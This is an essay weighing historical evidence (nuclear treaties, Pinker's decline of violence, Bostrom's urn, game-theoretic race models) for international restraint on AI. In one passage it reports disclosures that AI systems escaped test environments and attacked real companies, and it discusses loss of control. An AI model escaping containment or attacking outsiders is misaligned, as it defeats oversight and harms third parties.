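# Does humanity's record of violence and cooperation predict its response to dangerous technologies?

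## What it means to treat the human record as evidence

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use history to predict how governments and companies will behave. They cite wars fought and wars avoided, treaties on weapons and chemicals, and disasters that came before the rules meant to prevent them. Scholars often do this too. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain alone.

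Writers cite the same events as evidence for and against the prospect of international cooperation. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite the governance of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedent for governing AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* also draws on the nuclear case, but calls international cooperation "a highly unlikely solution". It notes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and that cooperation became possible only years later, after several near misses (incidents that could have led to a catastrophe but did not).

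AI risk covers several dangers. People may misuse the technology; *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) mentions automated cyberattacks and the synthesis of new pathogens. Developers may lose control of a system that pursues its own objectives. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* contrasts this with a nuclear weapon, a tool that stays under human control. A race between companies or states can also lead each of them to cut safety work to move faster, which makes both misuse and loss of control more likely.

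Collective action would mean that the competitors hold back together, or at least monitor one another. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) lists three mechanisms for this: verification (parties to an agreement checking that the others are keeping it), independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents. Proposals vary enormously in how much they would require the parties to give up. In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody should delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, which probably required little sacrifice from either. Persuasion calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. A history of agreements that required little sacrifice is poor evidence about ones that would require a lot, so a forecast of "cooperation" is of little use unless it specifies which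 kind of agreement it means.

### From the record to a forecast

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The record shows X (restraint, say, or reckless competition).
2. AI resembles the record in whatever produced X.
3. So expect X with AI.

People tend to leave out premise 2. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023, makes nearly the whole argument in two sentences: "Society has hit pause on other technologies" with potentially catastrophic effects, and "We can do so here." The resemblance it cites is that the technologies are all potentially catastrophic. That is the relevant resemblance if people paused the earlier technologies because they feared catastrophe, but if they paused because nobody stood to make much money from going ahead, the precedent is much weaker evidence that we can pause AI.

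An odd example shows why resemblance alone is not enough. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) takes it from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" has among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, and yet it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do so too. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link between the features that two cases share and the feature one hopes to predict. She also required that the cases not differ in anything essential to that link. The encyclopedia's verdict is that both conditions point the right way but are too strict, since people can argue plausibly from strong correlations whose causes they do not know. (Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning on the strength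 of a dozen similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity, with no causal account of why they went together.)

Whether a difference between two cases is essential depends on which outcome is being projected from one to the other and what caused it. If fear of retaliation by another government has kept nuclear weapons unused since 1945, the same mechanism would not apply to an AI system that nobody controls, because there is no government behind it to deter. If leaders instead held back because they feared a catastrophe that would also engulf their own side, the precedent fits loss of control fairly well. Both explanations start from the same record of non-use, and a long list of general similarities between AI and nuclear weapons would not settle which is correct.

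### How strong a conclusion

"Expect X" can mean at least three things: that X is possible, that X is likely, or that X has some stated probability. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

A single past case is enough to show that an outcome is possible, though not that it is likely. Such a case is an existence proof. One genuine instance of rivals holding back refutes the claim that they never do, and little more is needed to support the "can" in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Pessimists can use existence proofs too, since one ruinous arms race shows that others are possible.

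To show that an outcome is likely and not just possible, a forecaster has to count failures as well as successes and rely heavily on premise 2. Homeland Security News Wire makes a claim of this strength when it says "highly unlikely." So does the historian Niall Ferguson in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), where he writes, perhaps half in jest, that the chance of rational decision-making usually drops to zero when everyone begins talking about an issue. The word "usually" implies a count of past alarms, and the claim is only as reliable as that count.

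The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes between an analogy that makes an idea worth serious consideration and one that raises its probability. Its example is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that, because other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, it is not unreasonable to think that they have inhabitants. Susan Stebbing found this "not unplausible" because Reid concluded so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the other properties that might matter. In disagreements over AI, one person often defends a weak conclusion while another attacks a strong one, so they appear to disagree about history.

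To state a probability, a forecaster has to pick a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new case belongs, and then find the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose the set is 20 dangerous technologies and states restrained 6 of them. The base rate is 30%. Even if those 20 were a random sample of independent cases, which historical cases are not, the usual margin of error would run from roughly 15% to 50%. There is also disagreement over which cases belong in the set. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, calls nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy and prefers the Human Genome Project.

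The calculation also assumes a stationary process, one whose probabilities do not change over time. Throws of an ordinary die are stationary, so a long run of past throws is an excellent guide to the odds on the next one. If somebody repaints the faces between throws, the old results may mislead even though they are accurate. Institutions, weapons and the number of competitors all change from one decade to the next, so a base rate drawn from a century of cases may no longer apply.

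### Two games that look alike

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone showed restraint, but each party has a reason not to, or fears that the others won't. These are different obstacles, as two simple games show.

Two sides, which could be companies or countries, each choose to restrain themselves or to race. Each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. A side that restrains itself while the other races gets 0. Whether a side does better to restrain itself when the other does depends on what it would get by racing alone.

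| One side's payoff | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | 0 |
| It races, prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| It races, assurance game | 2 | 1 |

When racing alone has a payoff of 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing beats restraint whether the other side restrains itself (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Both sides therefore do better by racing, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 3. Trust does not help, because a side that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

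When racing alone pays only 2, perhaps because the lone racer runs into the disaster that everyone feared, the situation is an assurance game, which the literature also calls a stag hunt. Racing is still the better reply to a racer, but restraint is now the better reply to restraint. What a side should do depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Call that probability p. Restraint pays 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so on average it pays 3p. Racing pays 2 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when

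$$3p > 1 + p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At exactly 50% the options tie. (The same sum for the prisoner's dilemma gives 3p against 1 + 3p, so racing stays ahead by 1 at every value of p.)

The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. Fear of the rival raises it, and fear of the technology lowers it. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), R is the payoff when both restrain, T the payoff for racing alone, P the payoff when both race and S the payoff for restraining alone. Restraint is better when p, the probability that the rival restrains, exceeds (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. If falling behind means subjugation, and S drops from 0 to −5, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. If S stays at 0 but a mutual race is nearly as bad as falling behind, and P drops from 1 to 0.2, the threshold falls to about 17%.

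The number of players also matters. Suppose a company faces five rivals who decide independently, and restraint fails for everyone if even one of them races. To be 50% sure that all five will hold back, the company has to be about 87% sure of each.

### Which game, and how much trust

Researchers disagree about which game in game theory describes the AI race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts his model of American and Chinese competition from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that description of building nuclear weapons but rejects it for AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

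Two recent models suggest that there may be no single answer, because states' incentives depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the result. Suppose the states are equally capable, the contest is winner-takes-all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under the paper's formulas, each state then races regardless of what the other does if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Each pauses regardless if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, where each does better to pause only if the other pauses too. The paper is a preprint that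 has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern with a different model. Their two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour). At high risk only "pacing" is, and at intermediate risk both are. Both models assume a shared disaster, so their agreement is no evidence that real competitors perceive one. In any single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players do better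 than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. A dilemma appears only over the whole race, once the accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13%.

The human record is evidence about the payoffs, and so about which game people are playing, and also about p. It is hard to interpret because either game can produce the same behaviour. An arms race may be a prisoner's dilemma, or it may be an assurance game between sides that did not trust each other. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to consolidate America's technological advantage. We would expect that reaction from Soviet leaders who would have kept to a limit they trusted, but it is also compatible with leaders who meant to build a bomb whatever anyone offered them.

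Past restraint is ambiguous in the same way, since an agreement can change the payoffs. If inspectors in the prisoner's dilemma above catch a lone racer with probability q, and the other side then joins the race so that both get 1, racing alone pays 4 − 3q on average. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once q exceeds one third. If the chance of detection is two in three, racing alone pays 2 and the side that held back can expect 2/3 instead of 0, so restraint becomes worthwhile once p, the chance that the other side holds back, passes 25%. A treaty that held under inspection is therefore weak evidence about how the same rivals would have behaved without inspectors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing also becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while.

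Repetition can also change the game, but it helps only players who survive the early rounds. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth notes that players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma can reach stability, and he sees Cold War deterrence as an example. He doubts that AI is stable enough for this and suggests the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the worst result comes when neither swerves.

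Another difficulty with p is that each side's choice in an assurance game depends on what it expects of the other, and leaders form that expectation partly from history. If both sides conclude from the record that rivals always race, both will put p below the threshold and race, even where the payoffs would have supported restraint. A shared belief that rivals usually hold back could sustain restraint in the same way, but a side that holds back on this belief while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.

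## The case that the record supports optimism

Optimists about the record make claims of very different strength, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others. The most ambitious claim is that violence has declined for reasons that still operate, so we should expect it to keep declining. A narrower one is that rivals who have been frightened badly enough tend to build rules afterwards, even if they go on disliking each other. The most modest is that people have held back from dangerous technologies before, so we can't rule out that they will do the same with AI.

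### Violence has fallen, and for reasons

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that almost every kind of violence has fallen, over millennia as well as decades, and that we probably live in the most peaceful period in our species' history. Statisticians dispute the decline in war most, but his argument also covers other kinds of violence. By his figures, European homicide rates fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the 20th century.

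Pinker does not attribute this to a change in human biology. He thinks violence can come from several separate psychological systems, such as revenge and the urge to dominate, and that different circumstances trigger each one. He rejects the older idea that an aggressive drive builds up until something releases it, which would imply that a long peace makes violence more likely. He thinks people stay peaceful for as long as their circumstances favour it.

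He names five changes in those circumstances. States with a monopoly on legitimate force made it less tempting to attack a neighbour and less necessary to take revenge. Commerce made other people worth more alive than dead. Literacy, travel and mass media widened people's sympathies. Societies gave more weight to the interests of women. People got better at reasoning about their affairs, and some came to see violence as a problem to solve instead of a contest to win.

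These causes matter more to a forecaster than the trend does. Suppose burglaries in a town have fallen for ten years. A resident who knows only this might expect them to fall again next year, but wouldn't know what could end the decline. Now suppose the council has been putting up street lights, and burglaries fell street by street as the lights went up. Burglaries should then stay lower while the lights stay on, stop falling once every street has them, and not fall in a neighbouring town without lights. A forecaster who has only the trend must assume that the process behind it won't change, but one who knows the causes can check whether they are still present and whether they are present in the new case.

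Pinker says the decline in violence may not continue, and some of the causes he gives apply to AI better than others. A government's monopoly on force could restrain a race between American developers, but nobody holds such a monopoly over the United States and China. Trade makes war between those two countries more costly, but an AI race is not a war, and the hope of profit is a major reason companies race. Better reasoning probably applies best, because rivals who saw a shared hazard as a problem to solve would have less reason to race.

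Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) extends the argument to 15 measures of human wellbeing and then to threats to human survival. He worries about nuclear war and climate change, but calls existential risk as a whole a "useless category" and thinks that spreading fear of hypothetical disasters can itself do harm. He also takes self-driving cars as evidence that advanced AI will not destroy humanity by accident. Much of his optimism about AI is therefore a belief that the danger is small. That part of the book offers little reassurance to someone who thinks the danger is large, because it does not address whether rivals would hold back.

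Pinker writes that American scientists built the atomic bomb because they had to beat Hitler to it, and that without the Nazis there would quite possibly have been no nuclear weapons. He means this as a defence of science. But Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, similarly explains the behaviour of AI companies today as building something terrible because a worse party might build it first. Scientists who reasoned well and meant well still built the bomb, which is some evidence that reasoning alone does not stop a race to build dangerous technology.

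### Fear without goodwill

Pinker sees fear as a hazard, but others think it makes rivals cooperate. Their standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes chastened leaders on both sides who wanted to handle any future crisis better. The crisis had shown that the two governments could not communicate well enough, and in 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, proposes a similar AI hotline between Washington and Beijing, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents over existing lines.

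The direct line between the superpowers could work without trust because each wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen. It also required almost nothing of either side, so it is a poor guide to more demanding agreements. Something similar happened after India's first nuclear test. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the test showed that countries outside both blocs could get the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union each responded by pressing their own allies to do without it.

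The most detailed application to AI is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. It argues that binding international coordination on AI is close to impossible at present, but that a crisis might make it possible. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and regulators agreed new capital rules for banks. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed, and the paper treats it as a cautionary tale.

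On this account, the conditions that separate the successes from the failures are mostly in place before the crisis or settled soon after it starts. People have to see the event as an international crisis rather than an isolated failure. Someone the others accept as legitimate has to be able to decide quickly. Institutions that can carry out the decision usually have to exist already, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in 1986. Enough of the parties also have to gain from the reforms to sustain them after attention moves on. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance that they could adopt quickly after a disaster, and to give national AI safety institutes formal powers to act during one.

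This is a gloomy sort of optimism, and the evidence for it has gaps. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three case studies (the financial crisis, a 2017 ransomware attack and the pandemic) to cover different kinds of response, so the paper cannot show how often crises lead to rules. They acknowledge that crises often produce some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance. They also point out that the financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, which aligned their incentives. An AI accident that crippled one country and spared its rival might leave the two with opposing incentives.

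Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* raises a different doubt, that as policymakers get used to AI progress, each new development is less likely to spur them to act. The summer of 2026 offers a small test of the argument that crises prompt action. Shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their systems escaped test environments and attacked real companies, Daalder asked why the technology was still almost entirely unregulated. The lack of regulation may mean that the argument is wrong, or only that these incidents were much smaller than Chernobyl. Advocates of the argument would need to say in advance how bad an incident has to be, since otherwise they can explain away any failure to respond by saying the crisis was too small.

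Some writers want countries to agree on rules before a disaster happens. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argues that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers, however intense their competition. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that would not require trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, is more hopeful about trust. Its *Cold War to Code War* treats the verification measures of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American–Soviet negotiations of the 1970s, as a way to build trust that could lead to larger commitments.

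### Restraint has happened before

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, makes the modest argument at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She was writing for people who feared that AI might kill everyone but dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Many of them seemed to think that if a technology is possible and valuable, somebody will build it soon whatever anyone else does.

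She starts her reply with machines that nobody builds because nobody wants them. If a kind of AI would probably destroy the people who switch it on, it is useless too, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to make it. Somebody might still build it by mistake, or because they disagree about the danger.

She then lists technologies that seem valuable but that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. She notes that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her best example for AI is probably the genetic modification of humans. It could make a country more competitive, yet as far as she knows, countries have barely pursued it, even though they have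 no explicit agreement to avoid it.

Grace also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume, even where nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, so demand for a drug was enormous, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin until 1939.

One good example from Grace's list would be enough to show that people can deliberately slow a technology. But she also calls deliberate slowing "commonplace", and to support that she would need to count the technologies that people did not slow down. She describes the items on her list as guesses, and concedes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful. This weakens those examples, because giving up something useless is no evidence of restraint. Most of her examples are delays, not permanent bans, but a delay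 is enough for her argument because she thinks even a couple of extra years could help a great deal, since safety research would continue and politics might change.

Advocates of a treaty use the same kind of argument. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, concedes in Persuasion that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but replies that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The lack of nuclear attacks does not quite show that nonproliferation worked. Nonproliferation means stopping more states from getting the bomb, and the states that already have it may have refrained from using it for unrelated reasons. Daalder points out that governments do not let private companies own nuclear weapons, and that an elaborate international regime covers civilian nuclear technology. He also mentions a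 war under way to keep Iran from building a bomb. Other states imposed some of the restraint in the nuclear record by force, which makes that record a less encouraging precedent for an agreement between equals.

None of these people is relaxed about AI. Miotti believes that superintelligence could kill everyone and that no technical solution is in sight, but he thinks an international ban is well within the reach of existing statecraft. These beliefs are compatible because how dangerous a machine is and whether people can agree not to build it are separate questions. Pinker's position is nearly the reverse, since he doubts that AI is so dangerous and worries about people's fear of it.

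Grace (2026) has since put the point more bluntly. *An easy coordination problem?* notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk while they race to build it, and asks what exactly would stop them if they met and decided on a mutual pause. One reader replied that all of them except perhaps Musk hold borrowed power, which they may lose if their companies stop making progress. Another thought the elites themselves lacked the fear needed for a pause, a factor already discussed in the cases of Cuba and Chernobyl.

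### Pessimism that makes itself true

Some optimists add that pessimism about cooperation helps cause the races pessimists predict. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* says that talk of an AI race with China, along with the accompanying lobbying, "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition".

In the assurance game described earlier, restraint is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. Suppose both sides put the chance at 60%. Restraint then has an average payoff of 1.8 and racing 1.6, so both hold back and each gets 3. If commentators persuade both sides that the chance is only 40%, restraint averages 1.2 and racing 1.4, even though the technology and the game's payoffs haven't changed. Both sides then race and each gets 1, which makes the commentators appear to have been right.

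Grace's own model has the same structure. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, at a cost of 1. If anybody builds, there is some chance *d* that everyone loses 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. With *d* at 50%, each player should copy what the other does. Her payoffs imply that this holds for any *d* between 45% and 90%. In that range, restraint is the better choice when the chance *p* that the rival also refrains satisfies

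$$p > \frac{0.9}{d} - 1.$$

At a 50% chance of disaster, a player has to be more than 80% sure that the rival will cooperate before cooperating too. At 60% the threshold is 50%, and at 75% it is 20%. The exact numbers mean little, since Grace made up the payoffs, but here too fear of the technology lowers the threshold, which is roughly what the people who cite the Cuban crisis believe. Pessimism about AI can therefore be a reason to expect cooperation, provided that both sides share it.

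None of this applies in a prisoner's dilemma, where the pessimists are right. Even in her own game, Grace does not recommend holding back against an opponent known to be racing, and she thinks restraint makes more sense when combined with communication. In practice, Wagman says, each side needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Inspections could provide that confidence, but hopeful commentary would not.

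### What would have to be true

The trend argument works only if violence has fallen by more than luck would explain and Pinker's causes brought it down. Those causes must also operate between the parties to an AI race, and reduce their willingness to race as well as to fight. Even if homicide had really declined and we knew why, we could infer little about AI from that decline if the main cause was policing.

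The argument from crises depends on how often frightened rivals have adopted burdensome rules rather than doing nothing or arming themselves further. It also assumes that people will survive, recognise, and have time to respond to the first serious AI disaster.

Grace and the treaty advocates need much less evidence. One case would be enough if people with competitors gave up a feasible technology that was valuable to them, and did so because of the danger. Pessimism can be self-fulfilling only if the payoffs are those of an assurance game and decision-makers' expectations are close enough to the threshold for commentary to move them across it.

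## The case that the record supports pessimism

Pessimists can accept every case of restraint that optimists cite, but they doubt that similar restraint will be enough for technologies that are more powerful, easier to use, or likely to leave no chance to recover from a mistake. Four separate arguments support this doubt, and only the first is about human nature.

### Old emotions and new tools

On 9 September 2009, the biologists Edward O. Wilson and James Watson appeared together at Harvard's Sanders Theatre. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* (2009), the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson answered, "Yes, if we are honest and smart." He then qualified this hopeful answer by saying that humanity's real problem is that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", and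 that this was terrifically dangerous.

The mismatch argument builds on that remark. A man who lost his temper in the Stone Age could kill a few neighbours, but someone with the same temper who controls a nuclear arsenal could kill millions. Laws and institutions ought to guard against this danger, but they change more slowly than weapons do. The argument therefore assumes that people's inherited emotions lead them to bad decisions in modern conditions, and that institutions cannot catch up.

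The first assumption has a problem regardless of how well it fits the evidence on evolution, which is discussed later. If Pinker is right that European homicide rates fell at least tenfold in a few centuries, they fell among people whose inherited emotions stayed much the same. Those emotions therefore can't explain the change, and we can't use them to predict the direction of the next one. They also include fear, which is as old as anger and helped lead Washington and Moscow to set up their hotline.

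The second assumption depends on which institutions Wilson meant. Hymas (2014), in *A Star Wars civilization with Stone Age emotions*, quotes another version of his remark, which refers to "medieval institutions — most notably, the churches". If Wilson was thinking mainly of churches, his remark has little bearing on the mostly modern companies, regulators and treaty bodies that would have to manage AI. A better version of the argument would leave out emotions and compare how fast governments agree on rules with how fast technologies become dangerous. If governments take 20 years to agree on rules for a technology that becomes dangerous in five, they will be late even if their leaders are calm and kind.

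### Balls in an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

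His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough, any clever physics student could eventually have worked out how to destroy a city. If only one person in a million wanted to, that would be about 8,000 people today. Physicists did not choose to make bombs difficult to build, and they could not have known beforehand that bombs would be.

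The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

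1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People have very varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people could cause it, as with the easy bombs. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous harm. He imagines a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines, so whoever struck first would survive relatively unscathed. In Type-2b, many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. This could have happened if the climate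 had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.

Type-0 is an accident that even well-coordinated people would cause, because they have misjudged a hidden risk. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

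Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as Type-2a when the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to somebody more reckless. An agreement between developers could help in that case, but it would do much less to prevent a Type-0 accident, because all the parties could wrongly agree that it was safe to go ahead. Evidence that rivals can cooperate is therefore reassuring about some dangers but nearly irrelevant to others.

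### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose that one ball in 100 is black and people draw at random. The chance of drawing 100 balls without a black one is about 37%, so a clean record of that length would be unsurprising. Real draws are also not random, because some technologies have to come before others. Bostrom therefore says the urn must be "highly tubular". People had flint axes long before jet planes, and surviving centuries of axes was no guide to whether they would survive hydrogen bombs.

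Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin protective coating. Fire is practically unknown. Then chemists learn to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium ignites, and the fire breaks down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen. It could consume everything in its path. Until then, the inhabitants would have had a perfect safety record and no reason to suspect the danger. Nielsen also points out that people seldom discover dangerous weapons by chance. They use a better understanding of nature to direct their search, so if something has never happened by accident, that is poor evidence that nobody can make it happen.

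None of this shows that there is a black ball. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with the Friendly World Hypothesis, that people are extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make their own destruction nearly inevitable. We would expect to have survived so far in a friendly world, but also in a vulnerable one where people have not yet developed the dangerous technology, so the record gives little reason to prefer either hypothesis. This weakens the optimists' argument from survival, but also Bostrom's unqualified claim that we have been lucky. Ćirković makes the second point in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, where he says that luck is notoriously difficult to prove.

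### Objections to the urn

Ćirković's larger objection is that technologies grow out of one another through traceable steps, not by chance, so researchers could map them, identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing everything about every part.

Bostrom partly anticipates this. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colours, and favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but he thinks this would mostly buy time. John von Neumann was more doubtful. In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Even if he was wrong, a map would show rivals where the danger was without giving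 either a reason to stop first. Ćirković accepts that a map cannot guarantee a safe arrival, and presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's rather than a refutation.

He also objects that the number of people willing to destroy civilisation is not fixed. Totalitarian governments and ideologies help produce such people, so limiting totalitarianism would reduce the danger. Bostrom had already argued that even halving their number might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. Suppose the number needed is between one and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then makes a difference only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one, and the chance of that is about 6%.

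Bostrom says that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and he describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a powerful group would use such measures to pursue its own interests in the name of humanity, and they note how much violence people have already committed in that name. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots, and leaves open whether it would be desirable on balance. Hobson and Corry's objection is itself a pessimistic reading of the record, and it gives no reason to think that the urn is safe.

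### A small risk, repeated

The compounding argument does not require a black ball. An early speech on atomic energy, quoted in an online entry on the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, contains the basic thought: "It is not enough to make war rare." If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in every year that people have survived to, the chance of surviving *n* years is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

| Annual risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 500 years | Survive 1,000 years |
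|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

At any constant annual risk above zero, civilisation's chance of survival approaches zero over time. Its survival so far is only weak evidence of how large that risk is. Someone in 1945 might have thought annual risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely. Civilisation would have a 45% chance of surviving 80 years at the higher risk and a 92% chance at the lower one, so the fact that it survived should lead that person to favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

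But the conclusion fails if *p* falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at 1% and halves every 20 years. The annual risks then never add up to more than about 29%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 75%. If *p* falls too slowly, the chance of survival still tends towards zero. For example, if the risk is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years is 99/(99 + *n*), which is 50% after a century and 9% after a millennium. The chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the sum of all future annual risks is finite.

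Defensive technology may not bring the risk down that quickly, and *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives several reasons why. Each kind of attack may require its own defence, so if biology permits a million attacks and each defence takes a year to develop, developing them all would take a million years. Leaders must also decide to use a defence in time. For AI, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is similarly pessimistic about blocking every weapon of mass destruction, though it says defensive work could remove some risks. These are reasons to doubt that *p* will reach zero soon, but they don't show that it will stay constant. The number of possible attacks also matters less if a few general defences can stop most of them.

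Having more actors may also raise *p*. If each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, ten independent developers have a 9.6% chance between them.

### Scorpions and drivers

Rivals can also raise the risk on purpose. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared America and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Either could kill the other, but only by risking its own life. Kluth thinks the AI race slightly resembles this, but worries that the comparison is too optimistic for a technology as unstable as AI.

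He prefers the economist Thomas Schelling's account of brinkmanship. A government cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it too, but it can provoke its opponent and let the danger of an accident grow until somebody backs down. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The game is Chicken. Unlike in the two games described earlier, the best reply to a rival who is certain to race is to give way, so each side gains by appearing unable to stop.

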